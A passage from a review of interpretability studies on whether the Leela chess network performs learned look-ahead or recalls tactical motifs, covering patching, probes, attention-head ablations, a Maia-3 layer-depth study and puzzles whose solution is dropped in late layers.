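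The group suspected that Leela uses these *piece-movement heads* to analyse future moves as well as present ones. If the 3rd move puts a rook on h4, for example, the rook heads could pass information to other squares about what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, the group took the heads for the type of piece that makes the 3rd move and set to zero every weight through which other squares read from that move's target square. The one exception in each head was the weight between the move's starting and target squares, which the group kept so that the network could still represent the move but not its effects. For a rook, this removes about 1,800 weights, far more than in the L12H12 experiment.

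The test covered only puzzles whose line continues after the 3rd move, so that this move had consequences to analyse. In 60% of them, the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting off a random square, or cutting off the same square in the heads for other types of piece, had little effect. The drop therefore depends on both the square and the type of piece, and is not due to a general loss of information about that square.

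This is only a modest difficulty for a recalled-motif account, because that account allows for general circuits that work out how pieces move. The new element is that Leela appears to work out what a rook would do from h4 while the rook is still on d4, a step that any look-ahead procedure needs. But the squares a rook could reach from h4 on an open board are fixed by geometry, and Leela's input already includes facts of this kind, which a motif could also use. The experiment also doesn't show that Leela goes on to choose a 5th move and analyse that in turn.

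### Reading the third move with a probe

The patching and ablation results show that the 3rd move's target square matters, but they don't show that the network represents the move itself. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict the 3rd move from the network's values, and modelled it on how L12H12 compares two squares. It first predicts where the 3rd move lands, given the square where the 1st move lands:

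Pr(3rd move lands on y) = softmax over all squares y of [ (U h_y) · (V h_t1) + c ]

Here h_y is the network's list of 768 numbers for square y, and h_t1 is the list for the square where the 1st move lands. The probe learns the constant c and the matrices U and V, which compress each list to 32 numbers. The dot multiplies the two short lists entry by entry and adds the products, which gives square y a score. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

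A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, then predicts which square the 3rd move starts from, given where it lands. Each pair of matrices has only about 49,000 entries and must work for every piece, every pair of squares and every kind of combination in the dataset.

The group trained a separate probe on the values after each layer, using 70% of the puzzles, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached only 15%. The layer-by-layer results cover only the square where the 3rd move lands, although the group describes the 92% as accuracy in predicting the move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the test on their own set of solved puzzles and reached 90%.

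Probe accuracy would also be high if Leela were recalling motifs. A network that recognises the knight sacrifice probably also stores the fact that the rook mates on h4, and a probe could read it there. Comparing the trained network with a random one shows that Leela learned something, but that would be true whether it searches or recalls. Training the probe on some kinds of combination and testing it on others would better distinguish the two. The group didn't separate the puzzles by type when splitting them, so a motif that is common in the training puzzles is probably common in the test puzzles.

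The probe's success suggests that Leela records the landing square of the third move in much the same way across very different combinations. Jenner considered the probe more debatable evidence of shared mechanisms than the attention heads. That seems right, because a network that recalls follow-up moves could still record them in a common format.

The evidence would be stronger if researchers could use the probe to change the network's move. Jenner told Filan that removing the direction the probe reads often hurts the network's performance, but that other changes of similar size hurt it as much. The group had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela switch to a different move, whereas Bush and colleagues were able to change routes in Sokoban this way.

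Of the three lines of evidence, the intervention on a single weight in L12H12 is the hardest to explain as recall of tactical patterns. It is the most precise intervention, and it affects a link between moves that the network reuses across many positions. The strength of this evidence depends on how varied those positions are.

### The skew towards sacrifices

In 47% of the original puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, which usually means that the opponent captures the piece that just moved. Among the 22,500 puzzles left after filtering, the share was 83%. Little Demon 2 seems especially bad at finding sacrifices, so removing the puzzles it could solve left mostly sacrifices.

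Jenner and colleagues reported separate results for the roughly 3,800 puzzles in which the first two moves land on different squares. All the effects were noticeably weaker there. Most followed the same pattern, but attention head L12H12 was an exception. Removing its one weight between the 3rd and 1st target squares did less damage than setting its other 4,095 weights to zero. Patching the whole head also had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have a different function in these positions.

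This makes the L12H12 result easier to explain as recall of a motif. The head may help apply a broad template for sacrifices, in which a piece lands on a square, the opponent takes it, and a second piece strikes somewhere else. This template is much more general than the knight sacrifice on g6, since it covers many pieces and squares. It is still narrower than look-ahead, which should also work when the first move makes a threat and the opponent answers on the other side of the board.

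The results could still be explained by look-ahead. Patching the 3rd move's target square still has an effect in the smaller group of positions, so Leela uses information about the future move there too. Other heads may carry that information, but the study didn't identify them. The evidence that one component connects moves across unrelated combinations comes mainly from positions that involve a sacrifice.

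### The opponent's missing reply

If Leela plays out the knight sacrifice, Black's capture should matter too, since it opens the h-file for the rook. Yet Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the squares of the second move. They weren't sure why, or why the information is mainly on the squares where moves land and not where they start.

In most of the puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, so patching can't separate their effects. In the rest, the 2nd move's target square was not especially important. The group also tested whether L12H12 sends information about the 3rd move to the 2nd move's target square in these puzzles, and found an even smaller effect than for the 1st move's target square.

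One explanation in the paper is that the opponent's reply is usually obvious. This is plausible, especially because patching can only reveal information that differs between the original position and the altered one. With a piece added on h6, Black's natural reply is still to capture the knight, so swapping values between the two positions would leave that reply unchanged even if the network represents it. The paper also suggests that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. This fits the knight sacrifice less well, because the mate depends on Black capturing the knight.

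If the network were recalling a motif, it wouldn't need to represent the opponent's reply, since the pattern could link the knight on g6 directly to the rook on h4. The lack of evidence for the reply therefore fits recall, but these experiments are poorly suited to detecting a forced reply. Jenner mentioned another head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the group never studied it closely enough to include it in the paper.

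### What the conference version added

The main numbers are the same in the June 2024 preprint and in the version presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In the most substantial addition, Jenner and colleagues repeated the patching and ablation experiments but measured the log-odds of a win according to the value head. The results were broadly the same. L12H12 still mattered, with an average log-odds reduction of 0.49, and L14H3, a head in the last layer, was very important to the value output alone.

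The group expected this because the two outputs share almost the entire network. If Leela's evaluation depended only on general features such as material, changing the network's information about h4 should barely affect it. Instead, in the puzzles Leela solves, the evaluation depends on information about the future move. That information might still come from a recalled motif that feeds both outputs.

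The authors changed the abstract's description of their findings from an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead to "clear evidence" of it. The new wording is more suitable because experiments of this kind can't rule out every other explanation. "Clear evidence" is fair for look-ahead in Jenner's broad sense, but too strong for the general procedure p.b. had in mind.

Jenner and colleagues also became more careful about puzzles that Leela fails. In the preprint, they wrote that there was no reason to expect the network to represent the best line in such puzzles. In the later version, they wrote only that researchers wouldn't know which line to look for. Sandmann and colleagues have since found traces of the correct third move in puzzles that Leela gets wrong, which supports the change.

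### From chosen puzzles to ordinary positions

The 22,500 puzzles in the dataset are a small share of a collection that was already tactical. Jenner wrote on LessWrong that the look-ahead mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions, although the group didn't measure this. He also noted that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. Even if look-ahead decides most of these puzzles, it could have little to do with how Leela chooses a typical move.

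The experiments had to use puzzles with one clear line, because otherwise the correct third move would depend on the opponent's reply. This selection also means the experiments can't show whether Leela compares lines. Cruz later examined alternative lines and lines of up to seven moves in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*.

Jenner and colleagues identified a square where important information sits, a head that moves it and other heads that seem to analyse it. The biggest gap, which they list first among the limitations of their work, was that nobody had described the steps by which Leela arrives at the rook move. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, have since begun to break down the computation in Leela's attention heads and feed-forward steps into simpler parts. In a detailed case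 study, they found pathways that correspond to recognisable tactical considerations. To tell look-ahead from recall, researchers would need to trace such pathways in many different combinations and check whether the same steps produce the third move each time.

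## Longer lines, alternative lines and differences between tactical patterns

The evidence that L12H12 links a future move to the present one comes mostly from three-move sacrifices. A general look-ahead procedure should also handle longer lines, other tactical patterns, and positions with two good continuations. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz studied all three in the same Leela network, using patching, ablation and probes.

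### Labelling puzzles by where the pieces land

Jenner and colleagues split their puzzles by whether the first two moves land on the same square. Cruz extended this to a label with one digit per turn. The first move's landing square gets the digit 1, and each new square gets the next unused digit. A turn that lands on an earlier square repeats that square's digit.

The knight sacrifice is labelled 112 because the knight lands on g6 (1), the pawn captures it there (1), and the rook lands on h4 (2). In a 123 puzzle, the moves land on three different squares, as when a queen gives check, the king steps aside, and a rook mates from elsewhere. In a 122 puzzle, the player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved. In a 111 puzzle, all three moves land on one square, as in a series of captures. The label 121 rarely arises, because the player's own piece would normally still be on square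 1.

Longer lines are labelled the same way. If White sacrifices a piece on g6, then another on h7, and then mates on h4, with Black capturing both times, the label is 11223. Cruz puts an M in front of the label when the line ends in checkmate and an N otherwise, so the knight sacrifice is an M112 puzzle.

The label ignores which pieces move, where on the board they are and which squares they start from, so a single label covers many tactics that a chess player would call unrelated. Cruz divided the 112 puzzles into smaller groups according to their starting squares, and the patching effects were about the same in each group.

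For lines of three and five moves, Cruz used the roughly 22,000 puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had selected. Hard seven-move puzzles are rarer, so he built a new set of about 2,200 from the full Lichess collection of four million. He loosened the conditions by letting the weak network give the first move a probability of up to 20% and by ignoring how it rated the opponent's reply. Leela still had to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but not to the other four. He also built a set of 609 puzzles with two good lines.

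### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz concludes that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He too counts each player's turn as a move, starting with the move Leela is choosing, so chess players would call these seven moves a four-move combination.

Patching the square where the 5th move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move for most five-move labels. The size of the effect depended on the last three turns of the line, which Cruz describes with letters. Different letters stand for different squares:

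- **AAC:** the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player strikes somewhere else.
- **ABC:** the three turns land on three different squares.
- **ACC:** the opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures the piece that moved.

| Last three turns | Three-move label | Five-move label | Effect of patching the last move's square |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
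| ABC | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The order was the same for the 3rd and 5th moves. For the 7th move, ACC still had the weakest effect, but ABC and AAC had about the same effect. The order held there only among labels with the same opening turns, and all the effects were small.

Leela may still use the last move even though the effect for ACC is weak. If that move is a natural capture in both the original and the altered position, swapping the values on its square would change little.

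Cruz also trained probes to read the landing squares of future moves. In puzzles labelled 1123456, accuracy fell as the move became more distant. For the 7th move, accuracy was low and only slightly better than that of the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Together with the small patching effects, this suggests that the 7th move is close to the limit of what Leela represents.

The conditions on the seven-move puzzles were looser. Leela didn't have to find the 5th or 7th move even with the earlier moves already on the board, and the opponent's replies were not necessarily forced. In some puzzles, Leela may therefore have represented a different line from the one the probe had to predict. The probe could then understate how far Leela looks ahead, although the evidence for the 7th move is thin. Even a clear limit would fit both search and recall, since a network that searches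 might run out of layers and one that recalls patterns might have seen too few long ones in training.

As in the earlier study, patching found no significant direct effect from a separate square for the opponent's 2nd or 4th move under any label. But in puzzles labelled 12345, where every turn lands on a new square, probes could read the opponent's moves with high accuracy. So Leela does encode the replies, though there is still no direct evidence that it uses them. Some of this accuracy does not depend on training, since probes on the random network also did noticeably better for the first two moves than for later ones. Cruz suggests that common opening patterns may be responsible. The selection of puzzles could also explain the difference, since the filter kept only those in which even a weak network finds the opponent's first reply obvious.

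The 4th move, the opponent's reply, was harder to read from Leela than the 5th, the player's answer to it. If Leela played out the line in order, we would expect it to settle the 4th move first. The result looks more like a stored pattern that records mainly the player's own moves. But it could also come from the choice of puzzles, because Lichess puzzles have only one winning move at each of the player's turns, while a losing opponent may have several equally bad replies.

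### Different heads for different patterns

Cruz next patched one attention head at a time for each label. In puzzles labelled 112, patching L12H12 reduced the log-odds by 0.73, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to about 33%. This was the largest effect of any head for any three-move label. L12H12 mattered much less for the other labels. In puzzles labelled 111, L11H10 and L11H13 mattered more, but cutting the links between the squares of the line in those heads did little, so their role is unclear. No head stood out for 122 or 123.

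L12H17 matters in five-move puzzles but has little effect in three-move ones. Like L12H12, it carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st. Cruz associates it with lines that begin with a capture on the first square and whose 4th and 5th moves land on different squares. This description is incomplete, because L12H17 also had a strong effect in 12223 puzzles, which don't begin with such a capture. L12H17 was more important than L12H12 when the 5th move returned to the first square, as in 11231. L13H3, in the next layer, plays a similar but smaller role for some other five-move labels.

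Cutting head L12H12's link from the 3rd move to the 1st did more damage when the line ended in checkmate, while cutting the same link in L12H17 did more damage when it didn't.

This division of labour fits poorly with a general look-ahead procedure. Whether Black captures on g6 or moves the king, such a procedure would take the resulting position and continue. It would not obviously need one head when the opponent captures and another when the player recaptures. The lack of a head for 123 matters most, because these puzzles don't rely on a capture, so they best test whether L12H12's role extends beyond sacrifices. Cruz's results agree with the earlier finding that its role mostly doesn't.

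A network could still implement a general function with specialised parts. Nothing in training rewards Leela for using one head for everything, and many hand-written engines have special code for finding mates. In 123 puzzles, the job may also be spread over several heads. Patching one head at a time would miss this, and Cruz acknowledges that his methods can overlook such distributed effects. The head results are evidence against a single shared mechanism, but they don't show how many mechanisms there are or how general each one is.

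### A reusable step or a reusable pattern

Cruz found evidence against this specialisation, as L12H12 responds to the same patterns at different points in a line. It responds most to AAC, less to ABC and not at all to ACC, and this applies to moves 1-2-3, 3-4-5 and, more weakly, 5-6-7. When a line contains the pattern twice, the later one usually takes precedence. In the double sacrifice labelled 11223, for example, the head mainly carries information from the 5th move's square and much less from the 3rd.

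Leela seems to have learned something that it can apply at more than one point in a line, like a procedure that can be extended to greater depth. It then wouldn't need to store every pair of sacrifices as a separate motif. If it had learned each five-move combination separately, there would be no particular reason to expect it to treat them all this way.

The reusable part of Leela looks more like a pattern than a general step. A general step would work out the position after any move and find the next one, whatever squares were involved. The reusable part depends on whether the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. It resembles a broad template for sacrifices, which the network can apply to the second sacrifice in a line as well as the first. Jenner gave an example of this intermediate generality in a LessWrong discussion, *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition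 and lookahead/search?* A network might learn that with the king on h8, the pawn on h7 is effectively pinned and doesn't really protect g6. This would cover captures on g6 by any piece, not only the knight sacrifice. Cruz's patterns would be broader still, because they aren't tied to particular squares.

Even a reusable pattern could involve some real look-ahead. To recognise a sacrifice at moves 3-4-5, Leela may need to represent changes made by the first two moves, such as a pawn leaving the h-file. But most pieces stay where they are during a short combination, so both sacrifices may already be visible in the starting position, and the network could recognise them side by side. A good test would use puzzles in which the second sacrifice becomes possible only because of the first two moves. If L12H12 still carried information from the 5th move in those puzzles, Leela would have to be using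 something like an updated board.

In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 carries information from the 5th move's square to the 3rd move's square and directly to the 1st move's square. A procedure that works backwards through the line might be expected to pass the result one stage at a time, as the tree-climbing network of Brinkmann and colleagues does. L12H12 can't do this alone, because it runs only once per forward pass. Another head in a later layer would have to carry whatever L12H12 delivers to the 3rd move's square on to the 1st move's square.

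As with the 3rd move, earlier layers must have marked the 5th move's square as relevant, either by working through the line or by recognising the whole combination. A direct link is a useful shortcut for any network with a fixed number of layers, so finding one doesn't favour either account by much.

The regularities have exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, the head should mainly use the 5th move's square, but it carries information from the 3rd move to the 1st. In 12344 puzzles, Cruz expected some transfer from the 3rd move to the 1st, but the head seemed to be doing something else. The same is true of two of the seven-move labels. He also formed his hypothesis about the three patterns from the same results he used to support it, so a test on new puzzles would be valuable.

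Cruz sometimes describes these findings as a challenge to the view that neural networks merely match patterns, but he also acknowledges that his methods can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The second statement is safer to rely on. He describes what Leela has learned as "general pattern-matching mechanisms", which fits the results well and falls between search and recall.

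### Two good lines at once

To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz searched for positions where the network is torn between two first moves, which he calls branch A and branch B. He imposed these conditions:

- Leela gives each first move a probability of at least 30%.
- After either first move, Leela gives at least 70% to one reply, and then at least 70% to one follow-up.
- One branch is the puzzle's correct line, which has three moves and doesn't end in mate.
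- The 1st and 3rd moves of the two branches land on four different squares.
- The weak network finds the puzzle hard.

Of the 4,062,423 puzzles in the Lichess collection, 609 qualified. Cruz excluded mates because Leela seems to treat them differently, even when a mate is only a likely option. For patching, he chose altered positions in which both first moves were still legal but Leela rated them much lower. Patching one square therefore removes some of the support for a branch.

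Patching the square of branch B's first move consistently raised the odds of branch A's first move, and vice versa. This is expected, because Leela computes a move's score from the contents of that move's squares. More interestingly, patching the square of branch B's *3rd* move often raised the odds of branch A's *1st* move, so damaging the follow-up in one line made Leela more likely to choose the other. This effect was smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and it was clearest for the patterns to which L12H12 responds strongly. Cruz reports results for four small groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

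This is good evidence that Leela represents the follow-ups to both candidate moves and that both influence its output. We would also expect this of a network that searches, since damage to one line should shift its choice towards another.

But the shift would happen even if the network didn't compare the moves. The moves' probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one move's raw score raises the probabilities of the others. Suppose Leela gives 45% to each of two first moves, A and B, and 10% to everything else. If patching lowers only B's raw score by 1, B falls to about 23% and A rises to about 63%, although A's raw score hasn't changed. Cruz reports changes in log-odds, which include this automatic effect.

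A network that recalled two motifs would behave the same way. One motif would support branch A, the other would support branch B, and the final step would favour the higher score. This is a comparison in a loose sense, since Leela does end up preferring the line with more support, but it would count as search only if Leela compared the lines by how they turn out. The final step could pick the higher score in exactly the same way whether the scores reflected how familiar each pattern looks or the positions at the end of the lines.

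Testing whether damage to branch B changes the raw score of branch A's first move would help. If it does, the two lines must interact before the final step. Measuring the value output would also avoid the problem, because it estimates how good the position is and doesn't divide a fixed total among the moves. The informal check with two mating attacks that Jenner described to Filan used the value output, but it covered only a few puzzles.

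Cruz's ablations suggest that L12H12, at least, doesn't compare the lines. Where both branches fit the AAC pattern, the head moves information from the 3rd move to the 1st within each branch, but no significant information between branches. It does this even for a correct line that Leela doesn't choose, which fits what Sandmann and colleagues found in puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

Positions with two mates were harder to study. Cruz found no 112 puzzles in the Lichess collection where both of Leela's top moves lead to mate in two, so he made some by hand. In one simple example, Leela didn't choose either mate, although L12H12 still attended weakly to the right squares. After Cruz changed the position to discourage other moves, Leela preferred the mates and the head attended to those squares much more strongly. The head also linked the 3rd move of one mate to the 1st move of the other. Cruz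 reads this as a possible sign that the network evaluates several winning lines together. It could equally be a sign of a loose template, since a procedure that follows each line wouldn't need to link moves from different lines. A few handmade positions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Knight forks and playing strength

If Leela finds longer lines by repeating a step, longer lines should need more layers. Cruz's experiments don't measure this directly. A September 2026 study of another chess transformer measures how the depth of computation changes with playing strength, and includes results for puzzles of different lengths.

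Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used Maia-3, a network trained to predict which move a human would play. Maia-3 takes the player's Elo rating as an input, so Litman could make it imitate a beginner or an expert without changing its weights. The version he used has 23 million parameters and eight layers with 16 attention heads each.

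He began with forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. He included only forks of the king and queen, which usually win the queen. From human games on Lichess, he collected 500 forks for each of four types of attacking piece. For every position, he removed each attention head in turn and recorded how much the raw score of the fork changed. He repeated this at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500.

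Litman summarises the results as a *causal centre of mass*, the average layer of the heads weighted by the size of their effects. If only two heads matter, one in layer 2 with an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 5 with an effect of 0.2, the centre of mass is (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2) / 0.8, or 2.75. If the later head's effect were 0.8 instead, the centre of mass would be about 3.7.

For knight forks, the centre of mass moved 0.88 layers deeper between ratings of 700 and 2500, and it moved deeper at each of the 18 rating steps. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper. These figures cover only positions where the fork was Maia-3's top choice at every rating. Quiet moves and blunders also moved deeper, by smaller amounts, even though the blunders became less likely as the rating rose. Higher skill therefore shifts the computation deeper in general, but especially for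 forks.

Litman notes that this resembles the finding that people plan further ahead as they become more expert. But his results for other tactics are evidence against interpreting extra layers as extra look-ahead. He took 350 Lichess puzzles for each of several themes and measured how much further the solution moved than the best other move in the same position.

| Theme | Extra shift, in layers |
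|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.513 |
| Smothered mate (a mate by a knight) | 0.300 |
| Mate in one | 0.154 |
| Mate in two | 0.098 |
| Mate in three | 0.115 |
| Very long solution without mate | 0.097 |
| Sacrifice | 0.012 |

The three lengths of mate differ only within the margin of error, and the very long solutions are no different. For sacrifices, the extra shift is indistinguishable from zero. The kind of tactic predicts the shift much better than the length of the line does, as we would expect if greater skill comes with specialised pattern detectors.

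The heads responsible for the shift also look specialised. One head in layer 2 contributes about the same to forks at every rating. Two later heads, in layers 5 and 7, become four to eight times as important for knight forks as the rating rises, and account for 30% of the total effect at a rating of 2500. The layer 5 head attends in the shape of a knight's move and often links a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could fork it and another piece, a pattern that a strong player may see without calculating.

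This is only indirect evidence about Leela, because Maia-3 learns to imitate people, including their mistakes, while Leela learns to predict the results of a search. Litman also varied skill, not line length, so the study doesn't rule out that long lines need more layers at a fixed rating. The measure also leaves out the feed-forward steps, where some of the computation may happen.

Litman's earlier posts on a smaller version of Maia-3 give a reason for caution in interpreting the heads. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (2026) reported that the network mostly builds its representation of a knight fork from simpler parts, a check and an attack on the queen. One head in layer 5 seemed to be responsible. Removing it changed the fork's score by −2.78 on average over 100 positions, while removing any other head in that layer changed it by at most 0.14. Litman took the head for a fork detector.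 In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), he tested it on positions designed to challenge that reading and found that it mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

The first result was large and came from a clean intervention, but all the positions it relied on contained forks. The descriptions of L12H12 as a head that moves information back from a future move also rely on selected puzzles, and the head's behaviour outside the AAC pattern is still mostly unexplained. Its role across ordinary positions may be broader or quite different.

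## Solutions that appear in middle layers and are then dropped

Sandmann and colleagues looked at what Leela would play if it stopped after an earlier layer. They found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer ranks the winning move first, but the full network plays a different move.

Sandmann and colleagues first posted this work in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Iterative inference means that each layer improves a running guess. They reported that Leela's playing strength rises almost steadily from layer to layer, while its move probabilities fluctuate and correct solutions appear and disappear. They didn't test why solutions disappear. The newest version, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, makes the much stronger claim that Leela's look-ahead finds the right move and a learned preference for safe play overrides it in the last layers. The strength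 measurements barely changed between versions, so the new claim depends on the experiments added since.

### Reading a move from an unfinished network

The *logit lens*, which nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, feeds the internal values from a chosen layer straight into the network's output stage. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* applies the lens to Maia-3 and describes this as treating the layer's output "as though it were the finished product".

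This is easy in most modern language models because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Leela also rescales every square's list after each attention step and each feed-forward step:

new list = rescale(2.34 × old list + the step's adjustment)

Skipping the later layers would also skip their rescaling, and the policy head would receive numbers unlike those it learned to read. Sandmann and colleagues therefore adapted the lens as follows:

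1. They run the position through Leela normally, up to the chosen layer.
2. In every later layer, they set the adjustments to zero, so that nothing new enters the lists.
3. They keep the later rescaling, but leave out the constants that it normally adds.
4. They give the 64 resulting lists to the unchanged policy head and read the move probabilities.

Leaving out the constants is a judgement call, but keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

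A bigger worry is that the policy head was trained only on the last layer's output, so it may decode earlier layers incorrectly. Some researchers train a small translator for each layer to avoid this. But these translators are trained to reproduce the network's final answer, so they would tend to hide cases where a middle layer encodes a different one.

In one puzzle that Leela solves, Black sacrifices a knight on g3, White takes it with a pawn, and a rook mates on h6. After layer 12, the lens gives the rook move 52% and the knight move 28%. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that moving the rook at once may look attractive because it attacks along the h-file. But the rook move is also the 3rd move of the solution. The lens may be picking up this later move, which could be misread as a preference for moving the rook at once, because the rook starts and lands on the same squares in either case.

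### Strength layer by layer

Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament between the policies from all the layers, in which each pair played 400 games. Leela has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last.

| Policy read from | Elo in the tournament |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
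| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

The ratings suggest three phases. Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, gains less than 100 points between layers 5 and 10, and then more than doubles by the last layer, which alone adds about 600 points. Bots on Lichess that played from each layer's policy showed a similar pattern.

The middle layers may still do a lot during the slow phase, because the policy head can't use information about the 3rd move until heads such as L12H12 have brought it to the squares of the present move. The timing of the jump at layer 12 therefore fits look-ahead, but it would also fit a network that recognises patterns in its middle layers and delivers the results late. L12H12 can explain only part of the jump, because it matters mainly for sacrifices and the ratings come from whole games.

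Leela's ranking of the legal moves also settles late. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking with the final one in 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The median τ was below zero in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 12. In GPT-2, an early language model, it rose almost in a straight line. Late changes in Leela's ranking are therefore normal, so we should expect some puzzles in which the correct move ranks first in an earlier layer and then drops.

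### The forgotten puzzles

In a *forgotten puzzle*, a middle layer ranks the solution first but the full network doesn't. To collect these puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues applied the earlier filter for hard puzzles to the Lichess collection and left out mates in one. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the preceding moves had been played, so Leela can finish these combinations but doesn't choose the first move.

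This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves under the same filter. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solver gives up material during the line, and 45.6% end in checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the lens on other Leela networks of different sizes and found forgotten puzzles in every one.

In the main example, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table gives the probabilities of this capture, of a losing queen capture on h2, and of Leela's final choice, a queen retreat to c8.

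| Policy read from | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 (loses) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | under 0.1% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | under 0.1% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Full network | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

Stockfish puts Black almost five pawns behind after the retreat, so Leela gives up a forced win for a lost position.

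The solution already ranks first after layer 0, which is too early for Leela to have worked through a line. The next three moves in that layer's ranking are also queen captures, and all of them lose. The early preference therefore looks like a crude rule favouring captures, which happen to include the right move. Other forgotten puzzles begin the same way, so a solution's appearance in an early layer can mean very little.

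At layer 12, the losing capture on h2 drops from 23.3% to 3.3%, while the winning capture rises to 88.3%, so by then Leela distinguishes the two. In another forgotten puzzle, a mate in two that begins with a queen sacrifice on b1, three losing captures on b2 also fade sharply between layers 10 and 12. These are only two examples, but we'd expect information about follow-up moves to arrive in these layers. However, a well-learned motif could also separate good captures from bad ones.

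### Repeating the look-ahead tests

Sandmann and colleagues ran Jenner and colleagues' three main tests on the forgotten puzzles. Leela already gives the correct move a low probability in these positions, so they changed the rule for choosing altered positions to require that the alteration lower the correct move's log-odds by at least 1.

As before, patching had large effects on the squares where the 1st and 3rd moves land. In more than 10% of forgotten puzzles, cutting the single L12H12 weight between those squares lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5. In the example above, it lowered the move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting this weight did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together. Among the heads Cruz had identified, L12H17 and L13H3 behaved similarly, while L11H10 and L11H13 had no visible effect.

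On the forgotten puzzles, where the solution appears in middle layers and is then dropped, probes found the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap probably comes from those positions being harder for probes to read.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead "operates normally" in forgotten puzzles. This is fair in Jenner's broad sense of look-ahead, but the repeated tests still can't distinguish look-ahead from recalled motifs. The new dataset also can't show that head L12H12 has a more general role, since most forgotten puzzles involve sacrifices, where the head was already known to matter.

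Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the middle layers need this information to prefer the solution. They counted look-ahead as present when patching the 3rd move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares, which was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could use. In 2,068 of these, the solution also still led after layer 13. They then cut connections and checked whether the solution still led after that layer.

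| What they cut | Puzzles in which the solution lost its lead at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| L12H12's weight from the 3rd to the 1st move | 29.9% |
| L12H12's other 4,095 weights | 9.8% |
| Only the strongest of those other weights | 5.8% |
| The 3rd-to-1st weights in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |

The differences are clear enough to show that in a good share of these puzzles, the solution ranks first partly because of information about the 3rd move. Sandmann and colleagues treat the figures as lower bounds because the information can also travel by other paths. This is reasonable, especially since cutting a second head raised the figure. The solution stayed first after both cuts in more than half of the puzzles. Some of these probably resemble the example above, where a general preference for captures put the right move first from the start.

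### Where the solution loses its lead

Sandmann and colleagues trace the override mainly to the last layer's feed-forward step, the final calculation before the output heads. This step also makes an exceptionally large adjustment in ordinary positions.

The last layer explains only part of the forgetting, however. The solution was still the top move after layer 13 in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and another move had already overtaken it in the rest. Even so, the median probability of the solution fell from 26% after layer 13 to 16% in the final output, so the last layer often weakened the solution further.

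In solved puzzles, the last layer has the opposite effect, raising the solution's median probability from 47% to 80%. It also accounts for the largest gain in general playing strength. The last layer is therefore useful overall, but it goes wrong on the forgotten puzzles.

### Preferences for safe play

To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used the scoring terms of Stockfish 8, an older engine whose evaluation people wrote by hand. The terms measure things like material, king safety and threats. For each position, they worked out how every legal move would change a term, then averaged these changes using a layer's move probabilities as weights:

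preference = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the term)

Suppose a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves the player's king safety by 10 points and 30% to a move that reduces it by 20. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1.

Across four safety-related terms measured in the engine games, early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king, while later layers put more weight on protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This correlation across ordinary positions doesn't show that such preferences cause Leela to drop a particular solution.

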